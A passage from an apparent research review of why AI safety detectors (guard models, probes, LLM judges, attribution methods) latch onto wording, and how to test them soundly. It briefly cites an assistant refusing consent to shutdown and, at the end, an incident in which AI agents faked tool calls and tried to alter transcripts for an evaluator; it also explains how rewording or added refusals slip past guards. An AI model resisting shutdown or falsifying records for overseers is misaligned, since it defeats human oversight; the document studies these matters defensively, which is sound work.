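The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If φ is the log-probability of a harmful answer, a positive score means giving z more weight would make the answer more likely. Inverting H exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate the inverse or leave it out. Without it, the score only measures how well two gradients align.

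The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, of which only two carry the harmful advice, and a training example scores 3 points for each harmful token it helps to predict and 0.5 for each ordinary one. A harmless example that helps with 14 ordinary tokens scores 7, while an example that gives the same harmful advice in different words, and so helps with only the two harmful tokens, scores 6.

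### Early evidence of word matching

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, studied a BERT classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. When both sentences in a test pair used the same words, the most influential training examples tended to be pairs that shared many words. This is evidence that the classifier relied on word overlap, and that influence functions helped to reveal it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, cite the finding as evidence that influential examples share words with the test input. It supports this claim less well, because the overlap was between the two sentences within each training example, and many of these examples had little to do with the test pair.

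Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) provide more relevant evidence in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned a language model on sentences that state known facts, then tested whether attribution methods could find the sentences behind each fact the model had learned. They compared these methods with BM25, a search method that counts the words a sentence shares with the query, gives rare words more weight, and doesn't use the model. The table shows mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a correct sentence always comes first and 50 if one always comes second.

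| Method | Real facts | Invented facts, varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| Gradient similarity | 62.4 | 100 |
| Similarity of internal states | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| Gradients and internal states combined | 67.7 | 100 |

BM25 performed best on the real facts, where queries and training sentences often use the same words. It performed worst on the invented facts, for which Akyürek and colleagues wrote each name in four ways and paraphrased the relations between names.

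Wording may not explain the whole reversal. The invented facts were completely new to the model, but it may have partly known some of the real ones, which would leave gradient methods less to detect. The other methods also had an easier task than BM25, because they ranked only a small set of candidates that always included the correct sentences. BM25 won on real facts despite this disadvantage, which may also explain part of its loss on invented ones.

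Gradient similarity worked best when it used only the embedding layer, which stores one vector for each token. A text's gradient in that layer is zero for every token not in the text, so two texts can match there only through tokens they share, though context still affects how strongly they match.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found that the size of a model affects whether the training passages that most influence an answer share its words or its meaning. In one test, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters,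 the top passages had few words in common with the answer but similar themes. One was a scene in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay, and another was about a man close to death in a desert. In larger models, passages in one language also had more influence on answers in another.

However, Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training data. For some searches they first selected passages by TF-IDF, another measure of shared words, so they might never have scored an influential passage with entirely different wording.

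The small model's results may also be correct. An attribution method should find what affected the model, and a small model may learn to continue a phrase from unrelated texts that contain it. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of key phrases. If the model doesn't carry a fact over from one order to the other, a correct method should show almost no influence.

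### Scoring against a concept

Kowal and colleagues try to reduce the dependence on wording by replacing the probability of an answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. The concept is a direction v in the activations, such as a probe for "evil" or a sparse autoencoder feature. If a(x) is the model's activations on a test input x, the strength of the concept is f_v(x) = v · a(x), and the score becomes

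I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

(The paper leaves out the minus sign. With the minus sign, a positive score means the example strengthens the concept.) The test input's wording still matters, because the gradient of f_v depends on x.

The paper then derives two cheaper methods:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which leaves −∇f_v(x) · ∇L(z, θ).
2. Use the chain rule to write each gradient in terms of J, the matrix that describes how the activations change with the weights. The score becomes −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL is the gradient with respect to the activations.
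3. Replace J_test J_trainᵀ with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z). The test input has now dropped out.
4. Treat −∇ₐL(z) as the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the answer the model would have given itself. The resulting score, v · [a(training answer) − a(own answer)], is called the projection difference.
5. Drop the model's own answer as well. This leaves v · a(training answer), the "vector filter".

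Kowal and colleagues call these methods first-order approximations, but the derivation does not bound the error from steps 3 to 5. The vector filter is a linear probe applied to the training text. They acknowledge that it can give a high score to an example that teaches the model nothing new.

### Retraining on filtered data

To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. The datasets contain extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems, and half of each is harmless. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model, and had an LLM judge score its answers for "evil" or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

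The table compares the methods on the "evil" trait in Qwen. The times exclude approximating H⁻¹, which only the first two methods need.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Filtering compared with influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Better on all four datasets |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | Better on opinions and medical advice, less reliable on maths |
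| Vector filter | 57 seconds | Better on opinions and medical advice, sometimes failed completely on maths |

Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a score of about 1, while training on the selected examples produced a score about ten times higher.

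The vector filter's failure on maths fits the idea that it detects text that sounds evil, since a wrong calculation doesn't sound evil even if training on it has bad effects. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice, and the methods that use a concept direction also beat influence functions on Llama.

Kowal and colleagues also filtered OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Training Qwen2 7B on all the English data raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on a test of instruction following from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. This is a good practical result, but there was little harmful behaviour to remove.

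These experiments show that scoring against a concept can improve filtering, but they provide much less evidence that it does so by avoiding word matches. None of the four methods is a word-overlap method such as BM25, so the results don't show how well filtering by shared words alone would work. Averaging five test answers instead of using one also made little difference, although it should help if the wording of a single answer is the main problem. Five answers may be too few to test this.

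The direct evidence about meaning comes from one answer about revenge, which also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech. Influence functions gave the most weight to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave the most weight to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second list is clearly closer to "evil", but any method that searches for text resembling the "evil" direction would be expected to produce a similar list.

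That direction can also reflect surface form as well as meaning. Probes for harmful requests can respond to sentence form, and directions built from contrasting prompts can change with the wording of those prompts. If an "evil" direction partly represents a hostile tone, Concept Influence will rank hostile-sounding training examples higher and may miss harmful advice given in a friendly tone. Repeating the rankings with several directions for the same trait, each built from differently worded prompts, would help check for this.

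### Do the methods agree?

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families: those based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks, then used every method to score 1,000 training documents per model and task.

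Rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 0.5 accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, only the pairing of word overlap with embeddings exceeded 0.65.

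Schoenegger and Roth argue that methods can agree about pairs of documents even when their full rankings barely correlate. This seems doubtful, because their test uses a logistic regression with one variable and no constant, which can only follow the first method's order or reverse it. A method that ranked every document in the reverse of the first method's order would therefore get a perfect score. In general, the accuracy should be about (1 + |τ|) / 2, where τ is the share of pairs that the two methods order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a τ of 0.5 or −0.5.

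This may explain why gradient methods with and without the Hessian predicted each other well but had almost no average rank correlation. If their rankings agreed on some test items and were reversed on others, the positive and negative correlations would cancel out. For methods from different families, an accuracy below 0.65 implies a τ between −0.3 and 0.3, so their agreement is weak even if reversed rankings count as agreement.

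The families are therefore not interchangeable. For example, using BM25 to pick candidates for a slower gradient method would be risky, because BM25 could discard documents the gradient method would have ranked first. The disagreement doesn't show which family is right, though.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the top-ranked documents in 60 comparisons. BM25 often matched documents on repeated instructions and templates instead of the task. Gradient and embedding methods more often found examples with a similar structure or type of answer, but these similarities can be superficial too. In one coding comparison, nearly all the top documents from both BM25 and a gradient method shared only the layout of the answer, a block of code with no introduction.

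### Rewording the query or the training example

A few experiments have tested how wording affects attribution. In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that slight rephrasing could sharply reduce BM25's performance, as expected of a method that counts words. Han and colleagues deleted one word from each test input and recalculated the influence scores. Of the ten most influential training examples, 79% stayed the same when the deleted word was of middling importance to the classifier, but only 33% did when it was the word that counted most against the classifier's answer. But deleting an important word can change the meaning, so the change in ranking may have been correct.

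Chen and colleagues also used a kind of sensitivity test. Their training passages came from VitaminC, a dataset based on factual revisions to Wikipedia, where one version of a passage supports a claim and the other contradicts it. BM25 found the supporting passages with 59% precision, and internal-state similarity with 54%. An LLM that read the candidates and judged whether they supported the claim reached 88%. However, the LLM never examined the model under investigation, so it found text that supports the claim, not necessarily text that taught the model to make it.

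A more direct test of the query would keep the trained model fixed and paraphrase or translate the harmful answer. It would check that the new version still expresses the same behaviour, then compare the top 100 training examples before and after the change, with a placebo edit as a control.

Rewording the training examples is harder to interpret, because it can change what the model learns. One could train on the same bad advice written in two ways, one close to the test answer's wording and one far from it. A good method's scores should match each version's actual effect on the model, so the two scores may differ. Measuring those effects requires training again without each version in turn.

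### Why retraining is a stronger check

Removing the examples a method finds and training again tests whether they caused the behaviour. Counting how many of them are known bad examples measures how well the method matches the labels. Pan and colleagues did both in a second experiment, in which they mixed unsafe answers to XSTest prompts into the training data. The table shows the results of removing each method's top 100 examples from Llama 3 8B's training data. Before filtering, the model gave unsafe answers to 50% of the unsafe test prompts.

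| Filter | Unsafe examples among the 100 removed | Unsafe answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 19 | 25% |
| GradSafe | 45 | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57 | 50% |
| WildGuard | 59 | 15% |
| Attribution | 57 | 5% |

Attribution and Llama Guard 3 removed the same number of unsafe examples, but only attribution made the model safer. Pan and colleagues suggest that attribution found the examples that most affected the model. The harmless examples that each filter removed may also help explain the difference. The training data included 121 safe responses to XSTest prompts, many of them presumably refusals, and a filter that mistook these for unsafe examples would remove examples of safe behaviour. The figures are rough because there were only 20 test prompts, so a single unsafe answer counts for 5%.

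Retraining results can also be disappointing. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because changing a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 2.5% of ordinary fine-tuning data by its influence on how readily a model responds that a question has no answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had no consistent effect across four models.

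The same happened with safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows safety scores on harmful WildJailbreak prompts. The unmodified model scored 79.2%.

| Change to the selected examples | Ranked as strengthening refusal | Ranked as weakening refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 78.4% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| Double their weight | 77.9% | 78.4% | 79.3% |
| Rewrite the answers to refuse | 88.0% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
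| Rewrite the answers to comply | 33.4% | 47.1% | 34.6% |

Deleting the first group gave the same result as deleting the second. If the ranking were accurate and the selected examples mattered enough, the first deletion should have lowered the score and the second should have raised it. Rewriting the answers as refusals worked better on the selected examples than on random ones, so the ranking did find examples relevant to refusal. But Luo and colleagues point out that this doesn't test the original influence estimate, because rewriting changes what the model learns from an example. The rewriting also made the model refuse many more of XSTest's harmless prompts.

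The difference from Kowal and colleagues' results may come from the data. Their datasets were half harmful, so removing the harmful half removes most of what causes the behaviour. In ordinary training data, many examples may teach the same behaviour, so deleting 2.5% of them leaves plenty of others. Grosse and colleagues likewise found that influence was spread over many passages. So if deleting the top-ranked examples has little effect on the behaviour, that is weak evidence against the ranking, but a clearly larger effect than random deletion is strong evidence for it.

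Retraining could also test word matching directly. One run would leave out training examples that share the harmful answer's words but not its behaviour, and another would leave out the same number that share its behaviour but not its words. If only the second run produces a safer model, a method that ranks the examples with shared words higher is relying on words that had little effect on the model.

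## How the cases compare and how to design a sound test

The table summarises the main study from each of the nine cases.

| Detector | What changed | What stayed fixed | Main result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for harmful requests (Wang and colleagues) | Harmful content became harmless | Sentence frame | Probes still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions | None tested |
| Prompt-attack filters (Fomin) | Whether training included the test prompts' source | Model and training method | AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 | Seven tried, none closed the gap |
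| Guard models (Feng and colleagues) | An added refusal sentence | Prompt and harmful response | Seven guards newly missed 16.4% of harmful responses on average | Removing some heads and neurons cut this to 3.4% |
| Guard models (Pinneri and Louizos) | Wording of the response | Prompt and intended meaning | At least one paraphrase flipped 36–75% of confidently unsafe labels and under 1% of confidently safe ones | Training for equal scores, with mixed results |
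| Agent guards (Demirkiran and Ernstberger) | Language of the user's request | Record, proposed action and label | Small guards' flip rates exceeded the placebo by 1.5 points (French) to 4.4 (Amharic) | None tested |
| Guards and probes (Karne) | How openly a request states its aim | What it asks for | Detectors flagged 15–59% of the least explicit requests and 76–99% of the most explicit | Training on every level raised recall but also false alarms |
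| LLM judges (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) | An apology added to one model's responses | The rest of each response | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate for that model rose 15 points | A jury of three judges reduced the bias |
| Evaluation-awareness probes (Devbunova) | Prompt format | Purpose of the prompt | The probe classified 94.5% of reformatted user messages as tests | Training on all four combinations worked, but not on new sources |
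| Training data attribution (Kowal and colleagues) | Scoring against a concept, not an answer | Model and training data | Better filtering for the "evil" trait on all four datasets | The new score is itself the repair |

Seven of these studies changed the detector's input text. Fomin changed the training data instead, and Kowal and colleagues changed the attribution score. The results of the last two studies are useful, but they can't show that a particular feature of the wording changed a verdict.

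### Different causes need different repairs

Some shortcuts come from label imbalance, such as the lack of harmful responses with refusals in WildGuardMix. Developers can fix this by adding the missing kind of example, as long as they don't create a new imbalance. One of Karne's training sets introduced a new imbalance in indirect wording.

Other shortcuts come from the data sources. If every prompt in a dataset has the same label, giving its prompts more or less weight can't supply examples with the other label. This may be one reason reweighting did so little for Fomin's filters. Adding sources seems to help more. Both Fomin and Wang's team trained probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three of the same datasets.

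| Training data | Dolly (harmless): flagged | HarmBench: caught | AdvBench: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| All of Fomin's datasets except the one tested | 0.4% | 42.8% | 90.8% |

Fomin's probes did better on both harmful and harmless prompts. Part of the gain on AdvBench may come from training on HarmBench, which contains similar requests. Even with 16 training datasets, the probe missed more than half of the requests in HarmBench.

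A third group of shortcuts comes from the prompts researchers use to elicit a concept, as with deception probes trained on instructions to lie. Collecting more examples with the same prompt only repeats the cue. Several independently worded prompts are better, and evidence of the concept that doesn't depend on a prompt is better still.

The other cases don't fit these groups. Attribution can favour shared words because its score adds up contributions from every token. Nobody has traced the judges' preference for apologies to a particular dataset. The agent guards may have had too little training in other languages rather than learned a shortcut, because a request's language can't predict its label if all the training requests are in English.

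### Why rewording looks severe in one study and slight in another

Pinneri and Louizos report label flip rates of up to 83% for paraphrases. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that English rewordings changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo did. Much of this difference comes from how they counted.

The 83% comes from about 12 ambiguous responses, and the same guard's rate over all responses was about 1.2%. Pinneri and Louizos also count a flip if any paraphrase causes one, while the agent study compares one rewording at a time.

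This choice can have a large effect. Each of the six English rewordings changed between 4.6% and 6.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts. If a step counted as flipped whenever any of the six changed its verdict, the rate would be between 6.4%, if the same steps flipped each time, and 35.2%, if different steps did.

Feng and colleagues report both the average share of verdicts flipped by a single refusal sentence and the share flipped by at least one of their three. For WildGuard, these were 26.5% and 37.7%. The most effective refusal flipped 37.7% by itself, so the other two flipped no additional verdicts. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the share flipped by at least one refusal was nearly double the single-refusal average, at 6.0% compared with 3.1%.

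The studies also reworded different parts of the exchange. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the response that the guard had to judge, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the user's request. A guard can often do without the request because the agent's record contains the same information.

The guards also differ. Pinneri and Louizos tested older guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters, while the agent study includes much larger models from 2026. Size alone can't explain the gap, because the agent study's five small general-purpose models exceeded their placebo rates by only 0.8 points on average. Running the same guards on both kinds of text, with both ways of counting, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

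### Define the concept and look for giveaway words

A sound test starts with a written rule for the correct label. "Harmful" might refer to a user's intent, the content of a text, or the consequences of answering it, so the rule should specify which meaning applies. It should also specify which edits ought to change the label. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a change in the detector's verdict is an error.

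*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a benchmark for decisions based on a model's internal states, describes a task with an unusually clear rule. A user asks an assistant to perform an operation on a file, such as deleting it, and the request is unauthorised if the user has granted access only to a different workspace. Few safety concepts are this precise, but a rule is good enough to start with if two people can apply it and usually agree.

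Next, researchers should train a text-only baseline, such as a word-count classifier, on the same labels. An early version of *ObserverBench* included a test set meant to distinguish harmful, usable help from harmless discussion of the same security topics. A linear probe and a TF-IDF word-count classifier both solved it, even on a topic left out of training.

Erramilli tried removing the directions associated with words from the probe's input, but this also removed the signal the probe was supposed to find. He therefore rejected the test set. Adding more examples with the same vocabulary pattern would not have fixed it.

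Text baselines can come close to much more complex detectors. In *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, a word and character baseline had an average score across categories of 0.868, against 0.911 for a fine-tuned language model. On an outside dataset, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496, so the language model lost about as much as the baseline did.

For probes, the model's own answer is another useful baseline. In Erramilli's authorisation task, a score based on the model's preference for "block" over "allow" led to better decisions than the probe and almost matched the exact rule, so the probe was unnecessary. In a task that involved finding hidden backdoors in computer programs, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.868 for a text baseline and 0.830 for the best score based on the model's answers. That probe must have used information that neither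 baseline captured.

### Cross form with meaning

If harmful texts are commands and harmless ones are questions, no statistical correction can fully separate form from meaning. A test needs both harmful and harmless examples in every form it covers. Each combination of form and harmfulness also needs examples from several sources. With only one source per combination, a probe can learn which sources belong together, as Devbunova's paired probe may have done.

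Minimal pairs provide the closest control. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SSU-Bench, which tests vision-language models on combinations of an image and a request. In each of its 57 text pairs, the image stays the same and one word of the request changes. For example, the user shows a railing at a cliff edge and asks about standing "behind" or "beyond" it. Another 60 pairs keep the request and change a small region of the image, such as the colour of a traffic light.

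The image and the request are each harmless alone, so a model should need both. To check this, the researchers removed the image from the text pairs. The number of whole pairs judged correctly fell from 43 to 23 for Qwen2.5-VL 32B, from 39 to 16 for InternVL3 8B, and from 28 to 10 for Gemma 3 12B. Random guessing would get about 14. Qwen's 23 suggests that the single changed word gave away the answer in some pairs.

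### Have people check the labels, and measure the noise

People should label the edited texts without seeing the original label, the intended label or the detector's output. A language model can help screen the texts, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. For SSU-Bench, two annotators independently checked that each image and each request was harmless on its own and that each combination had the intended label.

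Reviewing 100 random paraphrases may not be enough. Even if reviewers find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, higher than some of the flip rates such tests measure. Researchers can learn more from the same effort by having people review every item whose verdict flipped, mixed with similar items whose verdict didn't, so that the reviewers can't tell which is which.

To measure noise, researchers should also repeat identical inputs and include a placebo edit. Extra spaces are a reasonable placebo for a light rewording but too weak for a larger edit. If the test adds a refusal, the placebo should add an unrelated sentence of similar length, as Feng and colleagues did. If the test deletes suspicious words, the placebo should delete the same number of ordinary ones.

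### Fix the threshold and hold out whole sources

Researchers should choose the detector's threshold before seeing the test results, using separate harmless texts that resemble its real traffic. Adjusting the threshold for each test set hides shifts in the scores that would cause errors in use.

In Erramilli's authorisation task, a probe separated authorised from unauthorised requests perfectly within each of four equal-sized groups, which differed in operation and format. But its scores had a different scale in each group. The system could block or escalate only the 20% of requests with the highest scores, and 63% of these came from one group. AUROC within each group would not have revealed this problem.

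An LLM judge's instructions work much like a threshold, so researchers should set them in advance too. Fomin tested a Llama judge with four prompts on attacks hidden in other text. The judge caught 11% of the attacks with one prompt and 93% with another, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

Researchers should hold out whole datasets, as Fomin did, rather than split texts at random. They should also hold out whole styles and the people or models that rewrite texts. For example, they should test a repair trained on GPT-4o's paraphrases on paraphrases by people and by an unrelated model. The held-out sources must also differ enough from the training sources. Fomin notes that his method understates the problem when datasets were built in the same way, and that it can overstate or understate the problem when they don't resemble real traffic.

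Leaving out each source in turn means training a new detector for each one. This takes minutes for a linear probe but could take too much compute for a large guard model. In that case, holding out two or three very different sources is still much better than a random split.

### Report both kinds of error and whole pairs

A flip rate doesn't show whether a detector got better or worse. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated requests into German, Nemotron 3.5 30B changed 6.0% of its verdicts, compared with 4.2% after the placebo, a difference of about 22 of 1,220 verdicts. But the model's false-positive rate rose by 4.7 points, so it blocked about 41 more safe steps. Subtracting the placebo flip rate hides the size of this increase because flip rates ignore direction, and the German flips mostly went one way.

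Whole-pair accuracy exposes another kind of failure. The next table shows the results for SSU-Bench's 60 image pairs.

| Model | Unsafe images missed | Safe images flagged | Single images right | Whole pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 24 | 8 | 73% | 47% |
| InternVL3 8B | 39 | 8 | 61% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 22 | 69% | 38% |

InternVL3 got 61% of single images right but only 25% of whole pairs, which is what random guessing would give. It usually answered "safe", while Gemma more often mislabeled safe images as unsafe. The models' scores separated safe from unsafe images better than their verdicts did, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.83, so a better threshold might help. Reporting AUROC alongside the errors at a fixed threshold shows this gap.

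### Count instructions as well as decisions

Suppose a guard changes 6% of its verdicts after translation and 4% after a placebo edit, on 1,200 decisions. That is 72 flips against 48, a difference of 2 percentage points. If all the flips were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 1,200] ≈ 0.0089, or 0.89 points

The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.3 to 3.7 points. It excludes zero, so the guard would seem to be sensitive to language.

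But suppose the 1,200 decisions come from only 58 instructions, each translated once. One odd phrase in a translation can then flip many verdicts together. If m is the number of decisions per instruction, here about 21, and ρ is the correlation between flips within an instruction, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The table shows what this does to the interval.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent decisions | 95% interval, in points |
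|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 0.05 | about 600 | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| 0.10 | about 400 | −1.0 to 5.0 |
| 0.20 | about 240 | −1.9 to 5.9 |

A correlation as small as 0.016 would make the interval include zero. Unequal numbers of decisions per instruction would usually widen it further. But because the comparison is paired, the interval would be narrower if the same borderline decisions tended to flip after both edits.

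Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by using a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 58 instructions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference from all the decisions for those instructions. If a single instruction caused all 24 extra flips, it would be absent from about 36% of the draws, and those draws would show no effect. The interval would then include zero, as it should, because trouble with one translation is very little evidence about the language.

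Adding more decisions for the same instructions would hardly help. With ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number would leave a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Spreading the same 1,200 decisions over 400 instructions would give an interval of 0.1 to 3.9.

Nemotron's German result is close to this example, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger's intervals, clustered by agent run, are probably too narrow for the same reason.

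### What these tests can and can't prove

A detector can fail a test even though the underlying model has the information it needs. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested failed on prompts that the underlying language models classified well when asked. SSU-Bench checks for this directly with a question about the edited part of each image, such as whether the traffic light is red. Models answered this question correctly in 61 of the 78 cases where they judged an unsafe image safe.

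A model can see a red light without recognising that crossing is dangerous, so these answers alone don't show that the models understood the hazard. But Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also strengthened the models' attention to the parts of the image that pushed their internal states most towards "unsafe". Without retraining, the models then correctly flagged 32 of the 59 hazards they had seen but missed. Saying "unsafe" more often would not explain the whole improvement, because the number of whole pairs judged correctly also rose from 66 to 93 of 180. The models therefore already had much of the information they needed but weren't using it.

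Passing a test can be just as misleading. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed, but it gave the same verdicts with no request at all. An invariance test therefore also needs a sensitivity test and a run that omits the edited part of the input, to show whether the detector uses that part.

Paraphrases can also change the meaning. One of Pinneri and Louizos's examples pairs "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country". Llama Guard 3's safety score was 0.50 for the first sentence and 0.02 for the second. The second is a familiar way of telling immigrants they don't belong, so the lower score may be correct. Human checks reduce this problem, but reasonable people will disagree about some sentences.

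Even when two requests ask for exactly the same thing, their wording can be real evidence about the user. Suppose 1% of the people who ask a certain question have bad intentions, and that 30% of them use a blunt phrasing, compared with 3% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the probability of bad intent after seeing that phrasing is

(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 9%

A detector of intent should therefore raise its score from 1% to 9%. A test that required equal scores would penalise this correct increase, while a test that compared only verdicts would do so only if the threshold fell between 1% and 9%. This reasoning does not apply to a detector that scores only what an answer would enable.

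Finally, testing with natural rewordings doesn't measure what an adversary can do. Ordinary users don't choose their words to fool a detector, so the share of single rewordings that flip a verdict is a fair estimate of how often they will see a flip. An adversary can keep trying, and 50 independent attempts with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once 64% of the time. Checking whether any paraphrase flips the verdict comes closer to measuring this risk, but it still leaves out an adversary's ability to learn from each failure.

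Fomin's paper says that its method doesn't test robustness to such attacks, and Pinneri and Louizos say the same of theirs. An adversary may not need to reword anything if it can falsify the record the detector reads, which a paraphrase test assumes is genuine. Erramilli describes a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents faked some of their tool calls and tried to alter the transcripts they expected an evaluator to read.
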